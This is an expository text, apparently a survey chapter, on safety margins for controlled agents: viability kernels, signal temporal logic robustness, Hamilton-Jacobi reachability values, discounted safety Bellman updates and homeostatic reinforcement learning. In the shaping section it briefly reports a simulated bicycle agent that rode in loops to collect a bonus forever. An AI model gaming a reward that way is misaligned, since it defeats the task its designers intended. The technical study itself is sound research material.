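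A scale can also come from the size of expected disturbances. If a sudden drain can take 10% of the energy but a sudden temperature jump is never more than 1 °C, then Q survives any single shock and P does not. Mesmoudi and colleagues did something similar in their cheese model, where one unit of distance is 2% of relative humidity, 1 °C, 1 gram of mass loss or one unit of respiration rate. Experts in the field chose these steps with sensor accuracy in mind. This is sensible because a distance of 3 then means three steps of a size chosen for a reason.

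The remaining candidate scale is the *cost of recovery*. A flat battery may need only a charger, while an overheated one may need replacing, which is a reason to weight the temperature margin more heavily. These scales can rank P and Q differently without any of them being wrong, because they measure different risks. Switching to Fahrenheit can also change the ranking, but it doesn't measure a different risk.

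### Corridors, corners and several constraints

In the middle of a corridor two metres wide, both walls are one metre away. The gradient of the distance to the nearest wall points toward the middle from either side, and at the middle there is no ordinary gradient. A robot that always moves half a metre along the gradient can start 10 centimetres left of the middle, land 40 centimetres right of it, and then keep moving back and forth between those two points.

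Borrelli and colleagues call the set of points with more than one nearest boundary point the *medial axis*. Cazacu and Rugină (2025), in *Sharp second order inequalities with distance function to the boundary*, exclude a similar *ridge set* from some of their inequalities, because the distance may not be smooth there. A generalised gradient fills the gap. It replaces the nearest point p with the centre c of the smallest ball that contains all the nearest points:

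∇g(x) = (x − c) / g(x).

In the middle of the corridor, c is the robot's position and the gradient is zero, so the robot can stop there. In the corner of a room, one metre from each of two walls, the gradient points away from the corner along the diagonal and has a length of 0.71. If the robot moves away from only one wall, its distance to the boundary does not increase, because the other wall is as close as before.

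The same kinks appear when an agent has several constraints with margins g₁, …, gₘ and combines them by taking the smallest:

g = min(g₁, …, gₘ).

This is the standard rule in signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses it. Its main advantage is that g is positive only if every constraint holds, but g isn't always the true distance. If a state violates two perpendicular constraints by 3 and 4 units, the minimum is −4, but the nearest permitted state is at the corner, 5 units away. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) treats such scores as underestimates of the distance at which the verdict would change.

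A weighted average of the margins has fewer kinks, but it can be positive when one margin is negative. A robot at 42 °C with 50% energy has margins of −2 and 50, so their plain average is 24 even though the robot is overheating. Other weights only change how much spare energy it takes to offset the temperature violation.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, looked for a score between the two. They objected that the minimum ignores everything except the worst constraint, so margins of 0.2 and 1 score no better than 0.2 and 0.2. A common smooth substitute for the minimum is

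−(1/β) ln(e^(−βg₁) + … + e^(−βgₘ)),

which approaches the true minimum as β grows. It errs on the low side, but the matching formula for the maximum, which handles requirements of the form "this or that", errs on the high side. With β = 10 and two alternatives that both fail by 0.05, it gives about +0.02, a pass for a requirement that has failed.

Their own score first scales the margins to lie between −1 and 1. If any margin is zero or negative, it averages the negative ones and counts the positive ones as zero, so good margins cannot cancel a violation. If all are positive, the score is

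((1 + g₁) × … × (1 + gₘ))^(1/m) − 1.

Under the new score, margins of 0.2 and 1 score 0.55, and margins of 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.2. In a test, a simulated robot had to visit two regions by set deadlines while random noise disturbed its controls. Plans that maximised the smooth minimum failed in 58% of runs, and plans that maximised the new score failed in 41%. But the new score also rewards longer visits, which helps with this task but doesn't apply when the only goal is to stay inside K. It also ranks margins of 0.2 and 1 above margins of 0.3 and 0.5, which is doubtful for that goal because a shock that cuts the smaller margin by 0.25 would cause a violation only in the first case. The minimum is the better guide if a single violation is fatal.

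### Distance, time and the effort of returning

Distance is only one way to grade states, and the alternatives answer different questions.

| Measure | Question it answers | Inside the kernel | In K but outside the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the edge of K | How large a shock would violate a constraint at once? | Zero or more | Zero or more |
| Distance to the edge of the kernel | How large a shock would make a violation unavoidable? | Zero or more | Negative |
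| Exit time | How long can the agent put off a violation? | Infinite | Finite |
| Cost of recovery | How much will it take to get back and stay within limits? | Zero | Positive, possibly infinite |

A cart 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second can stop in time, but one 20 metres away at 10 metres per second will hit the wall within 2.8 seconds whatever it does. Exit time ranks the first cart as safer, while distance to the wall ranks the second as safer. But exit time can't rank states within the kernel, where a well-run agent spends its time, because it is infinite for all of them. It is more useful when the kernel is empty. Aubin's *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* calls the states with the longest "life expectation" the *viability core*, and an agent that can't stay safe forever can still aim for those states.

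Neither distance nor exit time describes what happens after a violation. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) studies this in a model of a lake that turns murky when it holds too much phosphorus. Farms around the lake need to add at least a certain amount of phosphorus to stay profitable. One of Martin's measures is the *time of crisis*, the least total time the lake can spend outside K. It is zero in the kernel and infinite for states from which the lake can't return by the end of the period studied.

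Two such lakes can be the same distance outside the phosphorus limit even though only one will recover. If the limit is 0.5 and both lakes are at 1, the mud in each releases 0.5 a year, and farms add at least 0.1. With farm inputs at that minimum, a lake that loses phosphorus at a rate of 80% a year sees its level fall by 0.2 a year at first, and it is within the limit again after about a year and a half. If the other lake loses only 40% a year, its level rises by 0.2 a year and would keep rising even if the farms added nothing.

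Time of crisis also differs from *recovery time*, which *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) defines as the time after which the state stays acceptable. A lake that is murky for a year, clear for a year and murky for another year has a time of crisis of two years and a recovery time of three.

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, instead measured what a return to safety would require. Their model cell lives on food from its surroundings and dies if its store of self-reproducing chemicals runs out. In the region they call precarious, the cell is alive but will die unless the food supply improves. They grade each state in this region by the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell in time. When food is scarce, a cell with a large store needs only a small increase because it has time to wait, while a cell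 with a small store needs a large one. The measure therefore reflects how fast the cell is declining as well as its current state. Barandiaran and Egbert credit the philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo with the underlying point that an organism must avoid reaching the boundary while still moving outward.

Measuring the cost of recovery also requires a choice of scale. Martin's other measure is a weighted sum of the time the lake spends murky and the farmers' losses. Under this measure, the best policy temporarily cuts farm inputs below the profitable level so that the lake clears sooner, and the cut is deeper when murky time has more weight. Two states that are equally resilient under one of the measures can differ under the other, so somebody has to decide how much lost farm income is equivalent to a month of murky water.

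## The worst margin along a trajectory as a value function

The cart's distance to the wall gave it no immediate reason to brake. The *safety value* V gets round this by looking ahead. It scores a state by the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the agent acts as well as it can:

V(x) = max over controls of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(x(t)) ].

For the cart, g is the distance d to the wall, and the best control is full braking, which stops the cart after v²/4 metres. While the cart approaches the wall, then,

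V(d, v) = d − v²/4.

For the two carts 10 metres from the wall, the safety value is 9.75 at 1 metre per second and −90 at 20. For the cart 5 metres away at 6 metres per second, V(5, 6) = 5 − 9 = −4, so it is 4 metres short of the room it needs. (The formula lets the cart roll on through the wall, which is how it distinguishes a slight overrun from a bad one.)

V is the cart's spare distance. Its gradient, (1, −v/2), has a speed component, so at 6 metres per second, slowing by 1 metre per second has roughly the same effect on V as 3 extra metres of distance. Under braking strength u, V shrinks at the rate v(1 − u/2). Coasting at 6 metres per second reduces V by 6 metres every second, while full braking leaves it unchanged. An agent that picks the action with the best immediate effect on V will brake, even a kilometre from the wall, where there is no need to.

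The safety value also removes one of the problems with units. The straight-line distance to the kernel's edge depended on the unit of speed. For the cart at 10 metres and 6 metres per second, the safety value is 1 metre whatever the unit of speed, because the dynamics convert speed into stopping distance. But the dynamics can't convert the margins of separate constraints to a common unit. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, wanted a car on a slippery road to miss an obstacle without spinning. They had to divide the obstacle margin and the stability margin by chosen scaling factors before combining them, so the resulting value depends on those factors.

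### From the value back to the kernel

The states with V ≥ 0 form the viability kernel, under conditions needed only for the case V = 0. If a state is in the kernel, some path keeps g at zero or above forever, so V ≥ 0. If V is positive, some path's smallest margin is above zero, so that path stays in K and the state is in the kernel.

When the value is exactly zero, there may be no path that attains it. Suppose an agent must pick a number u greater than 0 and at most 1, and its margin then stays at −u forever. It can make the violation as small as it likes, so the least upper bound on its worst margin is 0, but every choice violates the constraint. Allowing u = 0 solves the problem. In general, the assumptions of Aubin's viability theorem, together with a continuous g, guarantee that some path attains the best value.

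V gives the kernel for every safety distance. For example, the states with V ≥ 1 form the kernel of the stricter constraint g ≥ 1. For the cart, these are the states from which it can always stay at least a metre from the wall. Margellos and Lygeros (2011) describe using such level sets to characterise viability problems indirectly. Conversely, in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, Aubin and Frankowska (1995) use a viability kernel to characterise the set of points on or above the graph of a value function, so a program that computes kernels can also solve optimal control problems.

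### The Hamilton–Jacobi inequality

Few systems have a formula for V as simple as the cart's. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead finds V by solving a partial differential equation. Suppose first that the constraints only have to hold until a time T, and let V(x, t) be the best achievable smallest margin between t and T. Then V satisfies a *variational inequality*, which Ganai and colleagues write with the opposite sign:

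min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x).

Each part has a plain meaning:

- g(x) − V(x, t) compares the present margin with the worst one from now on. It can't be negative, because the present counts as part of the period.
- ∇V · f(x, u) is the rate at which V changes because the state moves, and ∂V/∂t is the rate at which it changes because less time remains. Under the best control their sum can't be negative, since the worst margin still ahead can only stay the same or rise as bad moments pass.
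- The outer minimum requires at least one of these two quantities to be zero. If the worst moment is still to come, V stays constant while the agent heads towards it. If the worst moment is now, V equals g and is free to rise.
- V(x, T) = g(x) holds because at time T only the present margin is left to count.

If V converges as T grows, the time derivative disappears, leaving the inequality for staying safe forever. The approaching cart satisfies it because g − V is v²/4, which is positive while the cart moves, and the best rate of change of V is zero, under full braking. A cart rolling away from the wall also satisfies it. That cart will never be closer to the wall than it is now, so V = g = d, and V rises as the cart recedes.

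The safety value V often has kinks, as the distance to the nearest wall does in the middle of a corridor. At a kink, V has no gradient to put into the equation. Mathematicians therefore look for a *viscosity solution*, testing the equation at each kink on smooth functions that touch V there from above or below.

### Playing against a disturbance

Wind, a slope or another vehicle may also move the state. The game version of the safety value assumes that this disturbance, w, always does the most harm it can, and replaces the best rate of change by

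max over u of [ min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) ].

With this change the equation becomes the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs* inequality. Suppose a gust can accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case, the brake then slows the cart by only 1.5 m/s², and the value becomes d − v²/3. At 10 metres and 6 metres per second, the value falls from 1 to −2, so a cart that could stop in still air might not stop in time in the wind.

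*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the viability kernel as the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) instead computes the complement, called the *backward reachable tube*, which contains the states from which the disturbance can force a failure within the time limit. A cart in the tube may still avoid a crash if the gust never comes.

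The formula lets the disturbance respond to the agent's action. In the three-state system with steps of +1 and −1, every state was unsafe when the agent moved first. In continuous time, the order of moves makes no difference if the action and the disturbance contribute separately to the velocity, as the brake and the gust do, because the best choice of each then doesn't depend on the other.

### Why a minimum differs from a sum

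Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, and a sum of margins can prefer a trajectory that fails.

| Margins over ten steps | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | 10 | 1 |
| 5 at nine steps, −1 at one | 44 | −1 |

The sum is much higher for the trajectory with the violation, because nine comfortable steps outweigh a fatal one. The minimum, however, gives the same score to one step at −1 as to ten, so it is a poor guide when violations are survivable and their duration matters.

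An ordinary sum is misleading because it gives credit for good margins, but a sum that gives no such credit can avoid this defect. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sum identifies the right states exactly if each step's term is zero outside a target set and strictly negative inside it. If the target is the failure set and the agent maximizes the total, the total is zero when the agent can stay in K and negative when it has to leave. Discounting doesn't change this, since a negative number multiplied by a positive weight is still negative. However, every state in the kernel scores zero, regardless of its distance from the failure set.

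### Learning the value by discounting it

In discrete time, the worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the best next move. With s′ for the next state,

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

A program that knows the dynamics can start with V = g and apply this rule repeatedly. After n rounds, V gives the best worst margin over the next n steps. A state's value becomes negative in the same round in which Saint-Pierre's algorithm would delete that state.

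A learning agent usually starts from an arbitrary guess, and the rule may never correct it to the true value. For example, if a state has margin 3 and the agent can only stay there, its true value is 3. But the rule reduces to V = min{3, V}, which every number up to 3 satisfies, so a first guess of −100 never changes.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle with a discount factor γ. Imagine that after each step the process ends with probability 1 − γ and continues with probability γ. If it ends, the worst margin is simply g(s). If it continues, the worst margin is the smaller of g(s) and the best value available next. The expected result is

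V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

The new rule is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most e at every state, their maxima over actions also differ by at most e. Taking the minimum with g(s) can't increase the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γe. The rule therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. For the state that stays at margin 3, the solution is 3, and starting from −100 with γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1 after 44 updates.

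*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, obtains a contraction from a related discounted problem. In both versions, discounting changes the value function as well as the equation, and the result matches the true viability kernel only as the discounting vanishes.

### A doomed state with a positive value

Suppose an agent has no choices, and its margin goes 5, 3, 2, 1, −1 and then stays at −1. All five states have a true safety value of −1. We can compute their discounted values by working backwards from the last state.

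| Margin at the state | True value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | +0.35 | −0.85 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.91 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.95 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 0.9, the first state gets a positive value although failure is certain. Its value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.17) = 0.35, because its current margin of 5 outweighs the failure four steps away. The value correctly becomes negative only once γ exceeds about 0.93, and a longer slide would need a larger γ.

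Discounting can only overestimate the worst margin. For a fixed policy, the discounted value is a weighted average of the worst margins over the first step, the first two steps, and so on, and none of these can be below the worst margin over the whole future. Discounting therefore never classifies a safe state as unsafe, but it can classify a state as safe when failure is inevitable, which is the more dangerous mistake.

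It can also change what the agent does. Suppose an agent at margin 5 can either keep that margin for ten steps, counting the present one, and then fall to −1 permanently, or drop to margin 1 on the next step and stay there. With γ = 0.9, the path that ends in failure scores 2.91 and the safe path scores 1.40, so the agent takes the unsafe path. With γ = 0.99, the scores are −0.43 and 1.04, and the agent takes the safe path.

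The usual remedy is to raise γ towards one during training, but this weakens the contraction. With γ = 0.99, the guess of −100 takes 462 rounds instead of 44 to come within 1 of the right answer.

### Repairs from 2026

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, apply the discount in a different place. They multiply each future margin by a weight that shrinks with its delay, and only then take the minimum. In discrete time, for an agent that must avoid failure, the rule becomes

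V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }.

A positive weight can't turn a negative margin into a positive one, so V is negative exactly when the agent can't avoid leaving K. On the slide with γ = 0.9, the first state has the value 0.9⁴ × (−1) ≈ −0.66. El-Hajj and colleagues take this discounted value from earlier work by Jason Choi and colleagues. They add a proof that the matching update is a contraction whose only fixed point is that value.

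El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that drives at 1 metre per second, can choose only how fast to turn, and must avoid a disc. A small neural network learned the value, and its boundary around the states from which the car can avoid the disc closely matched that of a standard grid solver. However, the car has only three state variables, and the program computed its training targets from a known model of the car. El-Hajj and colleagues do not establish whether the method always converges when a network replaces an exact table.

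Discounting also has a drawback that the experiment doesn't show. The weights shrink to zero over an infinite horizon, so a bounded margin that never turns negative has a discounted minimum of exactly zero. Every state in the kernel therefore gets the value 0, and the agent can no longer tell a comfortable state from a marginal one. With γ = 0.9, a state whose margin will fall to −1 after fifty steps gets a value of about −0.005, and a learned approximation could easily miss such a small difference from zero.

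*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar tradeoff. It defines a discounted value that gives a reward only when the agent first reaches a base set without having violated a constraint. Discounting doesn't change which states have a positive value, but the size of that value depends on how soon the agent arrives rather than how far it stays from violating a constraint.

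Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, keep the positive margins. Instead of looking one step ahead, their update draws a random number of steps n, takes the smallest margin observed over those steps, and sometimes includes the current estimate of V at the end:

V(s) = expected value of min{ g₀, g₁, …, gₙ₋₁, b }.

Here g₀ is the current margin and g₁ is the next one. The term b is the estimate of V after n steps with probability δⁿ, and otherwise a number so high that it has no effect. The average look-ahead is 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. As λ approaches one, the solution approaches the true value, and the update remains a contraction as long as δ is below one. When λ and δ are both 0.99, each update at least halves the largest error, whereas an update with the discounted equation and γ = 0.99 may reduce it by as little as 1%.

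| Method | First state of the slide (true value −1) | State that stays at margin 3 (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues, γ = 0.9 | +0.35 | 3 |
| Fisac and colleagues, γ = 0.99 | −0.85 | 3 |
| El-Hajj and colleagues, γ = 0.9 | −0.66 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, λ = δ = 0.99 | −0.997 | 3 |

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 37 degrees of freedom. They disturbed the robot, for instance by pushing it or throwing balls at it, and compared each learned value with what happened next. The table shows what share of the states that led to a violation each method wrongly judged safe. The last column is for a network trained directly on the outcomes of complete runs.

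| Test | λ-reachability | Discounted equation | Complete outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.5% | 60% | 2.7% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 6.1% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 31% | 72% | 23% |

On flat ground in simulation, λ-reachability gave nearly all the possible warning time before a violation, while the discounted equation gave 22% of it. Most of this gain seems to come from the longer look-ahead rather than from removing the discount's bias. When Chen and colleagues set λ to zero, which leaves a one-step update with almost no discounting, the error in the same setting was still 47%. Each one-step update carries information about a fall back only one step, and they trained for only 2,000 steps.

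On the real robot, the method classified as safe between a fifth and a third of the states that led to a violation. A shorter look-ahead did slightly better on flat ground, probably because noisy sensors make distant steps hard to predict. The learned value describes one fixed walking policy, not the best available control, so a negative value means that this policy will fail, although another might keep the robot safe.

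### How far the computation reaches

Solving the inequality on a grid gives V at every point, with well-understood numerical error, but Ganai and colleagues found that such methods had reached at most six dimensions in practice. Recent progress has been in speed. Earlier work typically took minutes to hours per computation and then used the result as a fixed table. Weekly and Bayen solve a standard pursuit problem with three state variables 112 times a second on one workstation graphics card, and a four-variable problem with about a million cells 61 times a second. At these speeds, a robot can recompute its safe set when the wind changes or the floor gets wet, instead of relying on one computed for other conditions.

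Computation time grows as steeply with dimension as before. The four-variable grid has 31 points along each axis. With the same spacing and the same time per cell, a six-variable problem would take about 15 seconds, and the twelve-variable robot arm would take more than 400 years.

Neural networks avoid the grid by learning V from sampled states. Ganai and colleagues list learned values for systems with up to 112 dimensions, in a task with laser range readings. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, also use no discount. They fix a time limit, set V equal to g at the end, and train backwards one interval at a time, freezing V on each interval before moving to the earlier one. The fixed end point replaces the discount used elsewhere, but V then covers only the period up to the limit.

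Their method also avoids computing gradients of V. If actions and disturbances enter the velocity linearly, the best control is usually at one of its limits, such as full braking for the cart. So the program tries the upper and lower limit of each control, compares the values of the resulting states, and trains a policy to imitate the better choice.

On a network model with 80 state variables, the method wrongly judged 2.1% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 26% for a reinforcement learning baseline. Feng and colleagues could measure these error rates because the model splits into simple parts and has a known exact solution, which most systems of that size lack.

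When no exact solution is available, they test the claimed safe set statistically. For a simulated drone with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate, their network classified 3.73% of all states as safe. They could verify a region covering 3.65% of all states, meaning that at most 1% of the states in it lead to a violation, with a one in ten billion chance of error. The reinforcement learning baseline classified 68% of states as safe, but they could verify none of that region. The network's percentages are low because most randomly chosen starting states make it unavoidable that the drone will break its speed limits as it falls.

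Feng and colleagues used the largest inputs, training a value function for simulated car racing on overhead images of 128 by 128 pixels, together with the car's speed and steering. When this value function could override a poorly tuned driver, the car had no collisions in 50 trials, even on tracks not used in training. Without it, the same driver crashed in about half the trials.

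## Rewards derived from survival and homeostasis

The margin and the safety value both require someone to specify a constraint set. Animals learn to eat without a designer telling them how far their blood sugar may fall. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding to an animal to the extent that it brings the animal's body closer to a preferred state.

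### Reward as a reduction in drive

The theory describes the body by a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood glucose. Each has a preferred value, its *set point*, written c₁, c₂ and so on. The *drive* D measures how far the variables lie from their set points:

D = (|h₁ − c₁|ⁿ + |h₂ − c₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants m and n determine the shape. With m = n = 2 the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out. (The 2014 paper gives m = n = 1, which is actually the sum of the deviations.) The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

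rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is its squared deviation from the set point. A meal that takes an animal from 3 units below its energy set point to 2 units below gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. The reward for the same meal is only 3 if the animal starts 2 units below, and it is negative if the animal is already full. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the reward for the first meal falls from 5 to about 2.9, because the outer root makes each need count for less when another is large.

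Real animals show the same effects. Rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The theory also predicts risk aversion. A guaranteed deviation of 2 units gives a drive of 4, while an even chance of 0 or 4 units gives an average drive of 8, so the agent prefers a steady supply to a variable one with the same average. These predictions all require n > m > 1. If drive were the straight-line distance, the agent would be indifferent between the two supplies.

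### What the rewards add up to

An agent that maximises discounted reward also keeps its drive low over time. To see why, write out the sum:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ appears once with a weight of −1 and once with a weight of γ, and D₂ appears with weights of −γ and γ². Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Because the agent can't change D₀ and 1 − γ is positive, the policy that earns the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for trajectories that end at the set point. It also holds for trajectories that never end, as long as the drive stays bounded.

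Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward depends only on the first drive and the last. An animal that starves for a month and eats its fill on the final day receives as much reward as one that eats every day. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable, but this follows from their choice of reward rather than from stability itself. An agent penalized at every step by an amount equal to its drive would keep the drive low without discounting.

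If death ends the trajectory after w steps, the sum contains one more term, −γʷD_w. This is exactly what the agent would lose by staying at its final drive forever, so the reward makes dying equivalent to remaining at the deviation that killed the agent.

Rewarding an agent for reducing its drive works better than penalizing it for its drive at each step. If one agent lives forever with a drive of 2 and another dies on the first step with a drive of 10, drive reduction gives them returns of −2 and −10, so living is better. With the per-step penalty and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the returns are −20 and −10, so dying is better because it stops the penalties. This may partly explain why *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) got the best performance from the difference in drive among the rewards it compared.

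Still, drive reduction ranks death below survival only if every fatal state has a higher drive than every survivable one. Keramati and Gutkin's drive is symmetric around the set point, and they give 45 °C, 8 degrees above a set point of 37 °C, as a body temperature from which an organism never returns. People have recovered from 28 °C, which is 9 degrees below the set point, so the fatal fever has the lower drive and counts as the better state.

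### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Programmers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, and these can backfire. In one well-known case, an agent that earned a bonus for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. *Potential-based shaping* rules out such loops. The programmer picks any function Φ of the state, the *potential*, and adds

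γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are best. They also proved that no other kind of added reward for moving between states carries the same guarantee in every decision problem.

The proof rests on the same cancellation as before. Over an endless trajectory the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no policy can change that. (If episodes can end, the potential has to be zero in the final states, or the last term doesn't cancel.)

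Shaping therefore can't make an unsafe policy safe. Suppose a robot earns 10 by cutting across a forbidden area and 8 by going around it, and a programmer adds the margin as a potential to keep the robot out. If the margin at the start is 5, both totals drop by 5, to 5 and 3, and the robot still takes the shortcut. The added terms may guide it away from the edge early in training, but their effect fades as it learns.

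Drive reduction looks almost identical to shaping. With Φ = −D, the shaping term is D(s) − γD(s′), and the homeostatic reward differs from it by a single factor of γ:

D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The shaping term in square brackets has no effect on the best policy, but it makes learning easier by giving the agent immediate feedback on whether it is getting closer to its set point. The agent regulates itself because of the remaining term, a penalty of (1 − γ) times the next drive, which is only 1% of that drive when γ = 0.99. Drive reduction stops working without discounting because the penalty vanishes at γ = 1, leaving only the shaping term.

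### Evidence from animals

Ethanol lowers body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of it shortly after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

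A controller that only reacts to the current deviation can't warm up early in response to a cue, because there is no deviation yet when the cue appears. A homeostatic learner can, because warming up early reduces the total deviation over the following hours.

Another experiment separates reward from its physical effect. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, although each peck delivered the same amount of water to both groups. But how soon animals stopped drinking depended on the total amount of water, not on the route.

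Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and computes the reward from that estimate. This would explain why animals don't learn from water that bypasses the mouth, even though it relieves thirst, and why they do learn from saccharin, which meets no bodily need. But taste can't be the only basis for the reward. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated the body better.

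An artificial agent with such a reward would also regulate its sensor readings, so a faulty fuel gauge would mislead it just as saccharin misleads a rat.

### Rewards that move the set point

A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that people and animals often act against homeostasis, for example by overeating or taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin account for overeating by adding a bonus T, for very tasty food, to the reward from drive reduction. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each portion supplies K units of the nutrient, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With K = 2 and T = 12, the agent keeps its energy 3 units above the level its body needs.

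This fits the observation that animals overeat when tasty food is easy to get. But the bonus doesn't come from any bodily need, so some rewards in the model are not drive reductions. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that they can't yet account for rewards that aren't tied to a regulatory system, such as social contact and novelty.

The formula also has a consequence for artificial agents, which usually have a task besides looking after themselves. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes the reward

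r = r_task − λc,

where c is a cost for internal variables that leave their preferred ranges and λ sets its weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. A weighted difference can't ensure that by itself. If the weighted cost of a damaging state is 50, a task reward of 60 outweighs it, in the same way that a large enough T outweighs fullness. The cost would have to grow without limit near the dangerous states, or the task reward would have to stay below a known maximum.

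### Learning without visiting the extremes

Keramati and Gutkin argue that a homeostatic learner can learn to avoid a fatal state, such as a body temperature of 46 °C, without experiencing it. They simulated agents that could raise or lower a single variable by one unit per trial, starting 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge. At first an agent moves at random, so it is unlikely to take many steps in the same direction. Whenever it steps away from the set point, it receives a negative reward, which makes it less likely to take that step again.

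The average state of 100,000 simulated agents moved to the set point, and no agent went further than 61 units from it during 1,500 trials. Keramati and Gutkin found a similar bound with other settings and concluded that animals can learn to avoid extreme states they have never experienced.

However, the simulation has no lethal limit, so it shows a tendency, not a guarantee. If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died. These agents could also turn back at any moment, unlike the braking cart, which may already be outside the viability kernel by the time its driver notices things getting worse.

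### A preferred point and a boundary

Minimising distance to a set point and maximising distance to a boundary can require opposite actions. Suppose a robot fails if its battery reaches 0% or 100%, its set point is 60%, and its battery is now at 55%. Charging to 60% brings the drive to zero. But the level furthest from both limits is 50%, so an agent that maximises its distance to the nearest limit would run the battery down.

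Moving the set point to the middle of the safe region doesn't remove the conflict when there are several variables. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to feed itself. The animal has two nutrient levels, both with a set point of 0, and dies if either goes below −1 or above 1. Its drive is the sum of the squared levels. It also receives small penalties for poor posture and effort.

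| Nutrient levels | Drive | Distance to the nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 and 0 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| −0.7 and −0.7 | 0.98 | 0.3 |

Of these two states, drive reduction favours the first, where a small setback would kill the animal, and the margin favours the second. Each food ball adds 0.1 to one nutrient, and both levels fall by 0.00015 per 0.05-second step. In the first state the animal starves in about half a minute unless it finds the right food. In the second it has well over a minute and a half but must find both kinds. Which state is safer depends on where the food is, which neither measure includes.

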